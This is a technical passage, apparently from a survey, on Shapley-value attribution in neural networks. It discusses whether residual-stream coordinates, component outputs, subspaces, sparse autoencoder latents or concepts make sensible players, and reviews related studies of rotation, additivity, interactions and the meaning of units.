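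Other optimizers fit the pattern. *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (2026) compares nine of them on a small sensing task. The four that treat all directions alike, including plain SGD and Muon, each reached an error below 0.3 at some learning rate, while none of the five that scale coordinates separately did. *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training* reports far fewer outliers in models of up to 7 billion parameters when the optimizer doesn't handle each coordinate separately. *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization* (2025) describes a model with 1.4 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, that has no such outliers. That project used Muon but also changed the normalization and the embeddings, so the optimizer may not be the only cause.

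The reply from training is therefore partly right. In a model trained with Adam, the outlier coordinates are unusual and worth studying. But heavy tails don't show that each of the other thousand or more coordinates has a distinct role. The outliers also don't have to line up with coordinates for the network to work, since the models with built-in rotations worked equally well. Rotating a trained model leaves the outliers in the same directions, though they no longer appear in any single stored coordinate. Training singles out a set of directions, and a researcher can score these directly.

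### Rotations between training runs

If coordinates had stable meanings, models trained separately on the same data might agree on them, at least after reordering. McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, tested this on nine versions of Pythia-70m that differ only in their random starting point. McCann used a sparse autoencoder trained on one version's residual stream to reconstruct another's. In most layers, the reconstruction was worse than using the average activation every time. After McCann aligned the two streams with a single rotation, fitted on one batch of text, the same autoencoder explained 85% to 99% of the variance.

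The fitted rotations looked random. Their average distance from the identity was 31.99, and the predicted distance for random rotations of that size is 32.00. If training had aligned all the features with coordinates, some signed permutation should have been close to the fitted rotation. The best one was only about 7% closer than the identity, as expected for a random matrix.

Some of the apparent randomness could come from fitting the rotation, because the data determine the rotation only in directions where the activations vary. The rotation also doesn't remove all differences. It raised the average correlations between the activations of matching latents in two versions from less than 0.08 to only 0.25–0.44.

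The basis also drifts during training. An autoencoder trained on one checkpoint failed on another from the same run, though a rotation mostly repaired it. Coordinate scores from early in pretraining may therefore be of little use for understanding the finished model. Fine-tuning changes the basis less: Sweeney found that fine-tuned models keep 96% to 100% of their base model's coordinates in place, whereas separate pretraining runs, such as those of Qwen2 and Qwen2.5, stably shared only 0.5% to 3.1%. A researcher can thus reasonably reuse a coordinate's index from a base model in its fine-tuned versions, but not in a model pretrained separately.

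### The output as a fixed reference

The unembedding, the matrix that turns the final stream into logits, contains one vector for each token. These vectors rotate along with the stream, so the final stream's component along a token's direction is the same in every basis. The model's probabilities don't fully determine these directions, because adding the same vector to all of them shifts all the logits equally and leaves the probabilities unchanged. Subtracting the direction for "Rome" from the direction for "Paris" cancels any such added vector.

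Oskin (2026), in *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, compared two 12-layer models from different random starts, after aligning them by their unembeddings. Their outputs agreed well ($R^2$ = 0.81). But the sets of directions in which the models represented intermediate concepts were 89.7 degrees apart on average, compared with 91.4 degrees for random orientations and about 20 degrees for repeated measurements on one model. The task fixes the output directions but leaves those in the middle of the network largely free.

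Oskin chose these directions in advance. An extra term in the training loss pushed the early layers' activations to be uncorrelated along the axes of a randomly drawn basis. Seven of eight models trained successfully and adopted the basis. Their scores on two language benchmarks stayed in the normal range, though perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose slightly from 19.1 to 19.5. An engineer can therefore influence which directions stand out in the middle layers with little effect on the model's abilities.

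McCann's smaller experiments are consistent with this. In models that shared frozen output weights, a steering vector (a vector added to the stream to change behavior) worked equally well in another model if it affected a quantity that those weights read directly. Vectors for internal quantities transferred badly. None of the three vectors transferred properly between the Pythia models, which share no weights.

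*Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (Guda, 2026) examined 18 models with 7 to 120 billion parameters, using the direction of the predicted token as the reference. On prompts with one-word answers, the part of the stream closely tied to the prediction had fewer than 20 effective dimensions, even in the widest models. Interventions showed that the models also need the remaining thousands of dimensions at every step of generating text. The unembedding therefore provides well-defined players for questions about the next token, but these players cover only a small part of what the stream carries.

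### Normalization connects all coordinates

Even in a fixed basis, normalization makes the players interact, because every entry affects the divisor. An example is the stream (3, 4), with its first entry after root-mean-square normalization as the payoff.

| Intact coordinates | Stream | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | (0, 0) | 0 |
| Only the first | (3, 0) | 1.41 |
| Only the second | (0, 4) | 0 |
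| Both | (3, 4) | 0.85 |

The Shapley values are 1.13 and −0.28. If we hold the divisor at its original value of 3.54, they are 0.85 and 0. The second set leaves out how each coordinate weakens or strengthens the others, so we can't use it to predict what an ablated network will do.

Normalization enlarges the remaining entries most in small coalitions, which account for much of a Shapley value. If all entries are about equally large and the experimenter sets half of them to zero, normalization enlarges the rest by a factor of 1.41. If only one entry in a hundred is left, the factor is 10. Replacing entries with their averages instead of zero reduces the problem if those averages are far from zero, but many are close to it.

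Outliers have a large influence on the divisor. If one of 1,280 entries is 20 times as large as each of the others, it accounts for 24% of the stream's squared length, and setting it to zero enlarges all the others by 15%. An outlier coordinate can therefore have a large score even if every later weight on it is zero, because it affects the scale of all the other coordinates. The score correctly predicts the effect of the ablation, but it doesn't show that the coordinate carries information about the answer.

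### Later layers write to the same coordinates

After a coordinate is removed at one layer, later layers can write to it again. Suppose the embedding puts 1 into entry 200, the first layer adds 2, and the second adds 3, for a final value of 6. Zeroing the entry after the first layer removes 3. The second layer still writes to the entry, but it may not add exactly 3, because its input has changed. *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* traces such changes mainly to the MLPs and normalization, and partly to attention, which also brings in information from other positions.

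The researcher therefore has to specify whether the player is entry 200 at one layer or at all layers. Keeping the entry at zero at all layers also prevents every later layer from using it, so the score covers far more than the information present at any one point. If each layer is scored separately, the scores for each layer's coordinates account for the network's entire dependence on the input, so they can't be added across layers, as with conductance.

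### Players that survive a rotation

The alternatives to single coordinates differ in what the researcher still has to choose:

| Player | Same score after the stream rotates? | What remains to be chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Stream coordinate | No | The basis |
| MLP neuron | Yes | The baseline |
| Output of a head or MLP | Yes | The baseline and how finely to divide the network |
| Entry of a head's value vector | Yes, but not after a change of basis inside the head | The basis inside the head |
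| Fixed subspace | Yes, if it rotates with the stream | How to divide the stream into subspaces |
| Learned direction | Yes, if the learning method treats all directions alike | The other directions in the game |

The outputs of heads and MLPs are the safest players. Each output is a whole vector that rotates with the stream, so ablating it in the rotated network gives a rotated copy of the original ablated run. Every coalition therefore has the same payoff, and the Shapley values don't change. This holds for zero, mean and optimal ablation, and for replacing the vector with its value on another input. It fails if the experimenter replaces each entry with that entry's most common value, because those values depend on the axes.

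A fixed subspace is a set of directions that one keeps or removes together. Chormai, Herrmann and colleagues (2022), in *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces*, insert a virtual layer that splits an activation vector $a$ into perpendicular parts and adds them up again:

$$a=\sum_k U_kU_k^{\top}a$$

The columns of $U_k$ are perpendicular directions of length one that span subspace $k$. The virtual layer changes nothing in the network's output, but each part can now receive a score. For integrated gradients with a baseline of zero, it is

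$$R_k=(U_k^{\top}a)\cdot(U_k^{\top}c)$$

where $c$ is the average gradient. Turning the axes within a subspace leaves its score unchanged. In one example, Chormai and colleagues divided an image classifier's evidence for "basketball" into four subspaces, which responded to the court, the players' outfits, their faces and the ball.

To find the one subspace that matters most, they choose the directions with the highest average score over many inputs. These are the leading eigenvectors of the matrix $\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}[ac^{\top}+ca^{\top}]$. Ordinary principal component analysis would instead choose the directions in which the activations are largest or vary most, which may not affect the network's output. A weakness of choosing by score is that a single direction can score more than the whole payoff. In the earlier example with a total of 1, this method would choose the direction that scores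 1.5 and leave −0.5 for the rest.

Shapley values don't fit the formula for $R_k$. Chormai and colleagues therefore calculate them for single activations, or groups of them, and then pass the scores on to the subspaces in proportion to what each subspace contributes to each activation. In a residual stream, this would bring back the dependence on coordinates. It is safer to make the subspaces themselves the players:

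$$V(S)=f\Bigl(b+\sum_{k\in S}U_kU_k^{\top}(a-b)\Bigr)$$

Computing exact Shapley values for four subspaces of the residual stream requires evaluating only 16 coalitions. The values depend on how the researcher divides the stream, because splitting one subspace into two can change the values of the others.

Learned directions come from the data, so most of them also rotate with the stream. For example, the difference between the average activations on positive and negative sentences rotates because both averages do. The same holds for the direction of a probe trained to convergence with a penalty on the squares of its weights. A penalty on the weights' absolute values favors directions along the axes, so training after a rotation can produce a direction that isn't the rotated original.

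A learned direction's score also depends on which other directions are players. Suppose the stream is (1, 0), the payoff is $h_1$, and the first player is the direction of (1, 1). If the second player is the direction of (0, −1), the stream is (1, 1) plus (0, −1), and the first player scores 1. If the second player is instead the direction of (1, −1), the stream is half of (1, 1) plus half of (1, −1), and the first player scores 1/2. Integrated gradients give the same two scores, because a direction's score is independent of the other axes only when the axes are at right angles. A sparse autoencoder usually has many more latents than the stream has coordinates, so its directions can't all be at right angles.

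## Sparse autoencoder features as players

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) finds its directions by learning to rewrite a network's activations. It takes the activation vector $h$ at one place in the network, often the residual stream after a certain layer. An encoder turns $h$ into one number per latent, and a decoder adds up the latents' directions in those amounts:

$$z=\sigma(W_{\text{enc}}h+b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \hat h=\sum_i z_i d_i+b_{\text{dec}}$$

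Here $z_i$ is the activation of latent $i$, $d_i$ is its direction and $\hat h$ is the reconstruction. The function $\sigma$ sets most latents to zero and allows no negative values. Training brings $\hat h$ close to $h$ while keeping few latents active. Some SAEs limit the number of active latents with an L1 penalty, which grows with the latents' total activation. Others, called TopK SAEs, keep only the $k$ largest activations. With $k=64$ and 16,384 latents, more than 99% of the latents are inactive at each token.

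### The coalition formula

With a baseline of zero, removing an inactive latent changes nothing, so only the active latents need to be players. Ma, Mei and Sala (2026), in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, select the most active latents on a prompt and define the activation for a coalition $S$ as

$$\tilde h(S)=h-\sum_{i\notin S}z_i d_i$$

where the sum covers the selected latents outside $S$. They put $\tilde h(S)$ in place of $h$, run the remaining layers and record the payoff. The unselected latents stay as they were, and so does the reconstruction error $h-\hat h$, the part of the activation that the SAE fails to reproduce. With all selected latents intact, the network behaves exactly as usual.

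The alternative is to decode only the latents in $S$ and discard everything else. The full coalition's payoff then comes from running the network on the SAE's reconstruction, which may change the network's behavior. For example, suppose the activation is (3, 1) and the payoff is the product of its entries. Two latents contribute (2, 0) and (0, 0.8), which leaves an error of (1, 0.2). The original activation gives a payoff of 3, but the full coalition gives 2 × 0.8 = 1.6.

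| Reconstruction error | Neither latent | Only the first | Only the second | Both | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held fixed | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1 | 3 | 1.2 and 1.6 |
| Dropped | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.6 | 0.8 and 0.8 |

A researcher could also make the error a third player. The latents then get Shapley values of 1.0 and 1.2, and the error gets 0.8, so more than a quarter of the payoff goes to what the SAE failed to reconstruct.

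The error can be large even when the SAE seems accurate. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) trained SAEs on the activations of the language model Qwen-2.5-7B. The SAEs reproduce 99.96% of the variance in these activations, but nearly all of that variance lies along a single direction, and the SAEs miss 33% of the rest.

Holding the error fixed works at the layer where the experimenter removes the latents, but not at later layers, where the activation and its reconstruction error both change in response. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (Li, 2026) studied pairs of TopK SAEs on neighboring layers and found that removing one latent changed which latents were active in the next layer in 74% to 89% of cases. Predicting the next layer's latents with an updated set of active latents, instead of the original set, reduced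 the median error from 0.74 to 0.12 of the true change. But when Li wrote the predictions into the model and kept the old reconstruction error, the updated version predicted the change in the model's output worse, with an average error of 0.285 logits instead of 0.146. A game whose players are latents from several layers would therefore need new players for some coalitions, as well as a new reconstruction error.

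### Different dictionaries for the same layer

An SAE learns its directions from the data rather than using the stored axes, but two SAEs trained on the same layer can learn different directions.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) compared SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. They counted a latent as shared if its encoder and decoder vectors both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 (1 means the same direction) with those of its best match in the other SAE. Two SAEs with 32,768 latents, trained on one layer of the small model Pythia-160M, shared 42% of them. Two with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B shared 30%. Even with nine SAEs trained on the Pythia layer, about 35% of the latents in any one of them had no match in the other eight.

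Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2 and found more agreement. On average, a latent reappeared in 75% of the other runs. About 52% of latents were stable (reappearing in at least 95% of runs) and 10% were unstable (reappearing in at most 5%). Training on ten times as much data reduced the unstable share only to about 8%. At a similar sparsity, SAEs with an L1 penalty had 81% stable latents and 0.3% unstable ones, but they reproduced only 83% of the variance instead of 89%.

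The unstable latents from different runs span much the same subspaces, but their individual directions differ. Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that each run ends up with different axes within a shared region. This is a smaller-scale version of the rotation problem. It matters less because unstable latents have little effect on average. Removing random stable latents did much more damage than removing four times as many unstable ones.

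The top-ranked latents can be an exception. Delisle and Tan ranked the latents of several models by leave-one-out effect. In GPT-2, on average 47 of the top 50 had no match in another run, compared with about 27 of a random 50. The cause is the residual stream's outlier coordinates, whose extreme values make the activations vary mostly along one direction. An SAE can represent this direction with one latent, or with several latents at an angle to it whose perpendicular components cancel, and every run finds a different set.

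For instance, the vector (10, 0) is also the sum of (5, 5) and (5, −5). Removing one of these latents leaves a sideways part of 5 or −5. If the payoff drops by the size of the sideways part, each latent has a leave-one-out effect of 5. Removing both leaves no sideways part, so each has a Shapley value of 0. Shapley values might therefore rank such latents lower than Delisle and Tan's method did. But real SAEs had 38 to 106 such latents, and their sideways parts would rarely cancel this completely in partial coalitions.

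Delisle and Tan avoid the problem by removing the dominant direction before training and adding it back to the SAE's output. In the affected models, the share of top-50 latents with a match rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. The direction is less dominant in the two Gemma-2 models they tested, where the share was 87% and 92% without this correction.

The size of the dictionary also changes the players. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, compared SAEs with 768 to 98,304 latents on one layer of GPT-2. Some latents in the larger SAEs captured information that the smaller ones missed, and others split or merged the smaller ones' latents. A small SAE might have separate latents for "blue" and "square", while a large one has a single latent for "blue square". If the network needs both properties, "blue" and "square" score 1/2 each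 with the small SAE, and "blue square" scores 1 with the large one. Leask and colleagues doubt that training larger SAEs will produce one correct list of units, and recommend choosing the size to suit the task.

Effects between latents carry over from one SAE to another better when latents can be combined than when they are matched one to one. Li compared tables of how strongly each latent in one layer affects each latent in the next. Matching each latent to at most one latent from another training run reproduced 22% of a table, measured by its squared entries. Allowing combinations of a few latents raised this to 57%. A latent's score in one SAE may therefore not correspond to the score of any single latent in another.

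### How well separate effects add up

Scores for single latents are most useful if the latents' effects simply add up. An SAE's decoder is a sum, but the layers after it are not linear. Ma and colleagues measured how much this nonlinearity matters in 18 settings, testing Gemma-3 4B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1 8B on six tasks each: copying a name, subject–verb agreement, choosing a pronoun, recalling facts, the task with the two names, and comparing numbers. The payoff was usually the logit of the right answer minus that of a wrong one.

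For every prompt, they took the 16 most active latents at one token and sampled 384 of the 65,536 possible coalitions. They used 256 coalitions to fit a simple sum,

$$a(S)=\theta_0+\sum_{i\in S}\theta_i$$

and the other 128 to test it. Their measure, the SAE additivity residual, is the squared prediction error divided by the variance of the payoff. A residual of 0.05 means that separate effects leave 5% of the variation unexplained. The median over 1,000 prompts ranged from 0.015, for Mistral on the task with the two names, to 0.082, for Llama on pronouns.

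These residuals are small partly because the layers are late, so the network has less computation left after them. At the earliest layers sampled, the residuals for three of the tasks were between 0.11 and 0.28. The residual also grows with the number of players. In the smaller Gemma-3 1B, it rose from 0.046 with 6 latents to 0.087 with 20 on the number comparison. The residuals may therefore be larger in a game with every active latent than in the games with 16.

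To find out whether the latents themselves deserve the credit, Ma and colleagues compared them with rotated directions in the same subspace. They mixed the 16 contributions in a way that preserved their sum. With three contributions $a$, $b$ and $c$, one such mixture is

$$\tfrac13(2a+2b-c),\qquad \tfrac13(2b+2c-a),\qquad \tfrac13(2c+2a-b)$$

The full and empty coalitions are the same as before, but the ones in between differ. The latents had a lower median residual in all 18 settings, though the gap varied widely. The table shows five settings, each with 100 prompts and eight rotations per prompt.

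| Setting | Latents | Rotated directions | Prompts where latents beat the median rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, subject–verb agreement | 0.0218 | 0.1196 | 100% |
| Llama, comparing numbers | 0.0630 | 0.1776 | 100% |
| Gemma, recalling facts | 0.0556 | 0.0943 | 92% |
| Gemma, two names | 0.0213 | 0.0240 | 66% |
| Mistral, comparing numbers | 0.0646 | 0.0656 | 54% |

This is good evidence that latents are better players than random directions in the same subspace, but it doesn't show that they are the best players. Part of their advantage may come from the rotated coalitions being unnatural. Keeping only the first mixture above leaves minus one third of $c$, although an SAE never produces a negative amount of a latent. The amount removed also matters, since the latents' residual fell in eight of nine settings when Ma and colleagues removed only half of each contribution.

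An SAE that reconstructs activations more accurately doesn't necessarily have features whose effects add up. Across six SAEs on one layer of Gemma-3 1B, how often the simple sum of feature effects had the wrong sign was correlated with the additivity residual (0.27 to 0.43) but showed little correlation with the reconstruction error (−0.11 to −0.01).

Ma and colleagues sampled all coalitions with equal probability, so their fitted effects estimate Banzhaf values rather than Shapley values. About 79% of all coalitions of 16 latents keep between 6 and 10 of them, so very small and large coalitions count for much less than they would in a Shapley value. If the payoff were exactly a sum of separate contributions from each latent, Shapley values, Banzhaf values and leave-one-out effects would all be equal. The residuals are a few percent, so the three are probably similar. However, the errors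 could be larger when nearly all the latents are present or absent, because few of the sampled coalitions are that large or small.

### Pairwise interaction terms

When effects don't add up, the next step is to measure how pairs of units interact. Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2022), in *Faith-Shap*, start from the joint effect of two players beyond their separate effects:

$$\Delta_{ij}(S)=V(S\cup\{i,j\})-V(S\cup\{i\})-V(S\cup\{j\})+V(S)$$

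A positive value means each player adds more when the other is present, and a negative value means they partly duplicate each other. In the three-player example from the background section, players 2 and 3 have an interaction of −2 on their own and 25 − 18 − 21 + 7 = −7 when player 1 is present. The Shapley interaction index averages these values over all $S$, giving each size the same total weight, which yields −4.5. The Banzhaf version weights every $S$ equally and gives the same result here.

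The Shapley values already add up to the whole payoff, so these pair scores come on top of it and are not shares of it. Tsai and colleagues instead fit single and pair terms together, using a weighted regression over coalitions. They prove that only one such fit satisfies the extended Shapley axioms, including that all terms add up to the total. With two neurons, the fit is exact:

| What the network needs | Shapley value of each neuron | Own term of each neuron | Pair term |
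|---|---|---|---|
| Both neurons | 1/2 | 0 | +1 |
| Either neuron | 1/2 | 1 | −1 |
| Both or neither | 0 | −1 | +2 |

Unlike the Shapley value, the pair term distinguishes partners from substitutes and shows that the neurons in the last row have an effect. The drawback is the number of terms, since 16 latents form 120 pairs and 1,000 latents form almost 500,000.

Ma and colleagues added all 120 pair terms to their simple sum and tested how well it ranked new coalitions by payoff. The average rank correlation rose from 0.978 to 0.996, and it improved in all 18 settings. The loss from picking the coalition with the highest predicted payoff instead of the actual best one fell from 2.7% to 0.5% of the range of payoffs. Because more terms can make any model more flexible, they also tried replacing the pairs with 120 random groups of three. The pairs predicted the order better in every setting.

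However, pairs accounted for only 28% of the residual when Gemma compared numbers, versus 71% for Llama on the same task.

Interactions were much stronger in a steering experiment. Ma and colleagues took 16 published SAE directions, one in each of 16 layers, and added combinations of them to Llama's activations. The payoff was Llama's accuracy on 1,400 difficult multiple-choice questions.

| Model of the combined effect | Variation unexplained | Rank correlation |
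|---|---|---|
| Separate effects | 64% | 0.59 |
| Separate and pair effects | 39% | 0.78 |

Here, scores for individual features would be a poor guide to choosing a combination. Pair terms helped overall but lowered the rank correlation in 4 of the 14 subjects, including law and mathematics. In those subjects, the 137 coefficients may have fitted noise in the sampled combinations.

### Scores from a probe, tests on the model

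*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (Xie and Al-Moubayed, 2026) tests whether Shapley scores predict the effect of changing a latent. It uses movie reviews and an SAE with 32,768 latents on layer 7 of GPT-2 small.

They first trained two probes, a linear classifier and a small neural network, to tell positive from negative reviews by the latents' activations at the last token. The linear probe was 76% accurate and the neural probe 74%. They then scored the latents by their effect on each probe's output, using three methods: SHAP, integrated gradients, and the gradient multiplied by the difference from the baseline. For the linear probe, the three methods give identical scores by definition. For the neural probe, their rankings of 116 latents correlated at 0.42 to 0.80.

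To test the scores, Xie and Al-Moubayed increased each latent's activation inside GPT-2 and measured the change in the logit of "wonderful" minus that of "awful". This measures a latent's effect on GPT-2's output, whereas the scores measure its contribution to the probe's output. A latent could help the probe classify a review as positive without affecting GPT-2's next-word prediction. Low correlations between the scores and the logit changes could therefore mean that the scores misstate the latents' contributions to the probe, or that the probe and GPT-2 use different latents.

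| Score | Correlation with size of effect | Correlation with direction of effect |
|---|---|---|
| All three methods, linear probe | 0.256 | −0.054 |
| SHAP, neural probe | 0.279 | −0.157 |
| Integrated gradients, neural probe | 0.278 | −0.046 |
| Weights of the linear probe | 0.096 | 0.410 |

The scores were weakly related to the size of an effect but not to its direction. Agreement between the methods is therefore not evidence that they identify what matters in the language model. Even the correlations with size are fragile, since none of the results remained significant after correction for multiple testing when the analysis was repeated with ten random samples of 20 latents.

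The failure to predict direction is probably due more to averaging than to Shapley values themselves. For the linear probe, a latent's average score is its weight times the difference between its average activation on 2,000 test sentences and on 100 baseline sentences. Both samples come from the same collection of reviews, so the sign of this difference is largely due to chance. For example, a latent with a weight of +2 and average activations of 0.50 on the test sentences and 0.52 on the baseline sentences scores −0.04, even though it pushes the probe toward "positive". The raw weights don't depend on this difference, and they did predict direction.

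Scores for individual sentences support this explanation. Among the latents active in a sentence, the sentence's own SHAP scores correlated with the direction of ablation effects at 0.14 for the linear probe and 0.09 for the neural probe, while the averaged scores correlated at −0.31 and −0.44. The averaged scores correlated more strongly with the size of the effects for the neural probe (0.37 compared with 0.08), but the difference was not significant for the linear probe.

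Xie and Al-Moubayed also edited sentences so that they knew where the sentiment came from. In 100 sentence pairs, they either deleted the only emotional word or added a short clause such as "it was wonderful". A good method should give high scores to the latents whose activations changed. They measured this with the AUROC, the probability that a changed latent outranks one from a comparison group, so 0.5 is chance. SHAP scored 0.792 for insertions but only 0.520 for deletions.

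They suggest that a deletion spreads small changes over many latents. The edit's position may also matter, because the added clause always comes at the end, next to the token whose latents they scored, while the deleted word can be anywhere.

A more direct test would use GPT-2's own logit difference as the payoff, as Ma and colleagues did with their models, so that the scores and the interventions apply to the same system.

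### MinShap

*MinShap* (Zheng and Raskutti, 2026) takes the minimum of a player's marginal contributions, instead of the average, to find out which players are redundant.

In one example, a first variable determines a second, the second a third, and the third the outcome, with random noise added at each step. The payoff is the improvement in predicting the outcome. The Shapley values are 1/3, 5/6 and 11/6, although the first two variables add nothing once the third is known. The minimum contributions are 0, 0 and 1, so only the third variable counts as necessary.

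MinShap assumes null monotonicity, meaning that a player that adds nothing to one coalition also adds nothing to any larger coalition. Zheng and Raskutti prove that, under this assumption, a player's minimum contribution is zero exactly when its leave-one-out effect is zero. With exact payoffs, MinShap therefore finds the same redundant players as a leave-one-out test. Its advantage is that combining many noisy estimates can give a more stable selection than relying on one.

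For latents, they keep a subset, decode it and run the rest of the network, which leaves out the reconstruction error. They consider the assumption plausible because SAE features behave approximately additively, but acknowledge that interactions can violate it. The game where the network needs two latents violates it because each latent adds nothing on its own. MinShap would therefore classify both as redundant, even though the network can't produce the answer if either is removed. Ma and colleagues measured pair effects and found that interactions between latents are common, though usually modest in late layers.

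Another problem is that the proof treats contributions as non-negative. This is reasonable for predictions from data, because extra information can't make the best possible prediction worse. But a latent can easily lower a logit, and if it lowers the payoff in even one coalition, its minimum contribution is negative.

Zheng and Raskutti also give a condition that guarantees null monotonicity. It requires that a latent add nothing only if restoring it leaves the decoded activation unchanged. Restoring a latent always changes the decoded activation on inputs where the latent is active, so under this condition only latents that never activate would be redundant, and a researcher can find those without ablation. Null monotonicity could still hold for other reasons, but Zheng and Raskutti tested MinShap on ordinary statistical data rather than on latents.

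## From importance to meaning

Researchers often label a latent by looking at the inputs that activate it most, then interpret its Shapley value as the importance of the labeled concept. But the label and the score come from different evidence. Suppose a neuron's activation is 5 on every input, and later layers depend on that constant. Under zero ablation, the neuron may get the highest score in its layer, but it carries no information about the input, so it can't represent a concept in the input. Another neuron may fire only for dogs but score zero because it has no effect on later layers.

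### Three claims about a unit

"This neuron stands for dogs" can mean three things:

- The neuron's activity goes along with dogs.
- One can read from the activation whether there is a dog.
- The network uses the activation as information about dogs.

A neuron that is active on 60% of dog photographs and 40% of others correlates with dogs, but anyone who relied on it to recognize them would often be wrong. Conversely, suppose two neurons are each +1 or −1 equally often, and the concept is present when they agree. Neither neuron alone correlates with the concept, but a classifier that reads both can identify it without error. Even when neurons correlate with a concept and a classifier can identify it from them, it doesn't follow that the network uses that information. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) gives the example of tree rings, which carry information about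 a tree's age even though no system uses it.

Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, considers a language model that wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical. One explanation is that the model treated "waltzes" as a verb. This explanation requires that some activations carry information about parts of speech, that the model use that information, and that the information can be wrong. *Representation in large language models* (2025) rejects the third requirement. It also objects that Harding ties each representation to one task, which makes the claims less general. Shapley values have the same limitation, since each is defined for one payoff.

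An activation can misrepresent a word, which suggests a more precise test than ablation. An experimenter can change the activation from "noun" to "verb" and check whether the model then treats the word as a verb. The swapping experiments on GPT-2's first MLP were tests of this kind, because they replaced the original content with wrong content instead of deleting it.

### Selective neurons

An early dispute about image classifiers concerned the step from the first claim to the third. A neuron is class-selective if it responds much more to one class of images than to the rest. *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (2018) reports that a neuron's selectivity had little relation to how much overall accuracy the network lost when researchers ablated it. Selectivity was also only weakly correlated with the largest loss for any single class (absolute value about 0.22). *Revisiting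 the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) reports the same result for overall accuracy, but finds that selectivity predicted a neuron's importance for specific classes reasonably well.

The payoff explains part of the disagreement, because losses in some classes can cancel gains in others. But *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) points out that ablating a neuron sometimes harms a different class from the one it responds to most strongly, which is harder to reconcile with labels. According to *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020), Leavitt and Morcos penalized selectivity during training. This did little harm to the networks' performance, and some improved.

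### HINT: the concept as payoff

Wang, Lee and Qi (2022), in *HINT*, built the concept into the game. They took concepts from a hierarchy in which a husky is a canine, a canine is a mammal and a mammal is an animal, although the image classifiers they studied had learned only the labels at the bottom. The method has three steps:

1. Calculate how strongly an image's class score responds to the activations at each location in a hidden layer. After scaling these responses to between 0 and 1, assign locations at or above 0.5 to the concept and the others to the background.
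2. Train a linear classifier to distinguish the concept's locations from the background and from other concepts.
3. Divide the output of this concept classifier among the layer's neurons.

For the third step, Wang and colleagues draw a random set $S$ of neurons, leave their activations unchanged, and randomize all the others. They retrain the concept classifier on these altered activations, then repeat the procedure with neuron $d$ unchanged as well. The neuron's score is

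$$\phi_d=\frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{r\in R}\left|\frac1M\sum_{i=1}^{M}\bigl(L^{S_i\cup\{d\}}(r)-L^{S_i}(r)\bigr)\right|$$

where $R$ is the set of all locations, $M$ is the number of random sets, and $L$ is the retrained classifier's output. If all sets are equally likely, the score is closer to a Banzhaf value than to a Shapley value.

A retrained classifier can learn to ignore the randomized neurons and rely on the others, so the score measures how much a neuron adds to what a classifier can read from the layer. As with conditional replacement, a neuron that the network doesn't use can still receive credit. HINT therefore supports the second claim but not the third.

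Wang and colleagues write that their score satisfies all four Shapley axioms, but taking the absolute value breaks efficiency and additivity. If a neuron raises the classifier's output by 0.3 at one location and lowers it by 0.3 at another, its contributions average zero but its score is 0.3. The absolute value also hides the direction of an effect. In the VGG-19 network, neuron 199 scored highly for both "bird" and "car". Its activation maps show that it switches on at birds' heads and off at cars' wheels. Labeling it "responds to birds and cars" would therefore be wrong, even though it helps the classifiers recognize both.

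To test the ranking, they trained an "animal" classifier on only some of a layer's neurons and used it to locate birds in photographs. The table shows how often the predicted box matched the true one well enough.

| Network | Top 10% of neurons | Random 10% | Top 80% | Random 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 66.6% | 56.2% | 64.8% | 61.5% |
| ResNet-50 | 60.2% | 4.7% | 80.2% | 76.5% |
| Inception-v3 | 49.0% | 14.2% | 56.2% | 53.0% |

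The highest-scoring neurons clearly carry more information about animals than random ones. Finding out whether the original networks use these neurons to recognize animals would have required ablating them in those networks.

### Semantic Shapley values: concepts as players

Two years earlier, de Mijolla, Frye and colleagues (2020), in *Human-Interpretable Model Explainability on High-Dimensional Data*, had made the concepts the players. They used a second model that describes an image $x$ by a few variables $z(x)$, such as an object's size and position, and turns such variables back into an image $\tilde x(z)$. The payoff is

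$$V(S)=\mathbb{E}_{x'}\Bigl[f\bigl(\tilde x(z_S(x),\,z_{\bar S}(x'))\bigr)\Bigr]$$

where $f$ is the classifier's probability for a class and $x'$ is another image. If only "size" is in the coalition, the classifier receives an object of the original size with its other properties taken from $x'$. This usually gives a more natural picture than splicing the pixels of two photographs.

One test of the method used a rule that classifies simple shapes by the number of white pixels in the top half of the image. Vertical position and size received most of the credit, as they should. In a network trained to predict which celebrities people had labeled attractive, gender had the largest influence. The usefulness of the scores depends on the variables, however. In a model of handwritten digits, one variable mixed stroke thickness with the size of the hole in the digit, so its score couldn't be attributed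 to either property alone.

De Mijolla and colleagues treat the classifier as a black box, so their scores show which properties of an image affect the prediction, but not which neurons represent those properties. The papers that immediately followed kept this approach. *Latent SHAP* (2022) removes the need to turn variables back into images, and *Combining Counterfactuals With Shapley Values To Explain Image Models* (2022) uses an image generator to vary the chosen attributes. *Improving Explainability of Disentangled Representations using Multipath-Attribution Mappings* (2023) adds a check that each variable captures the part of the image it is named after.

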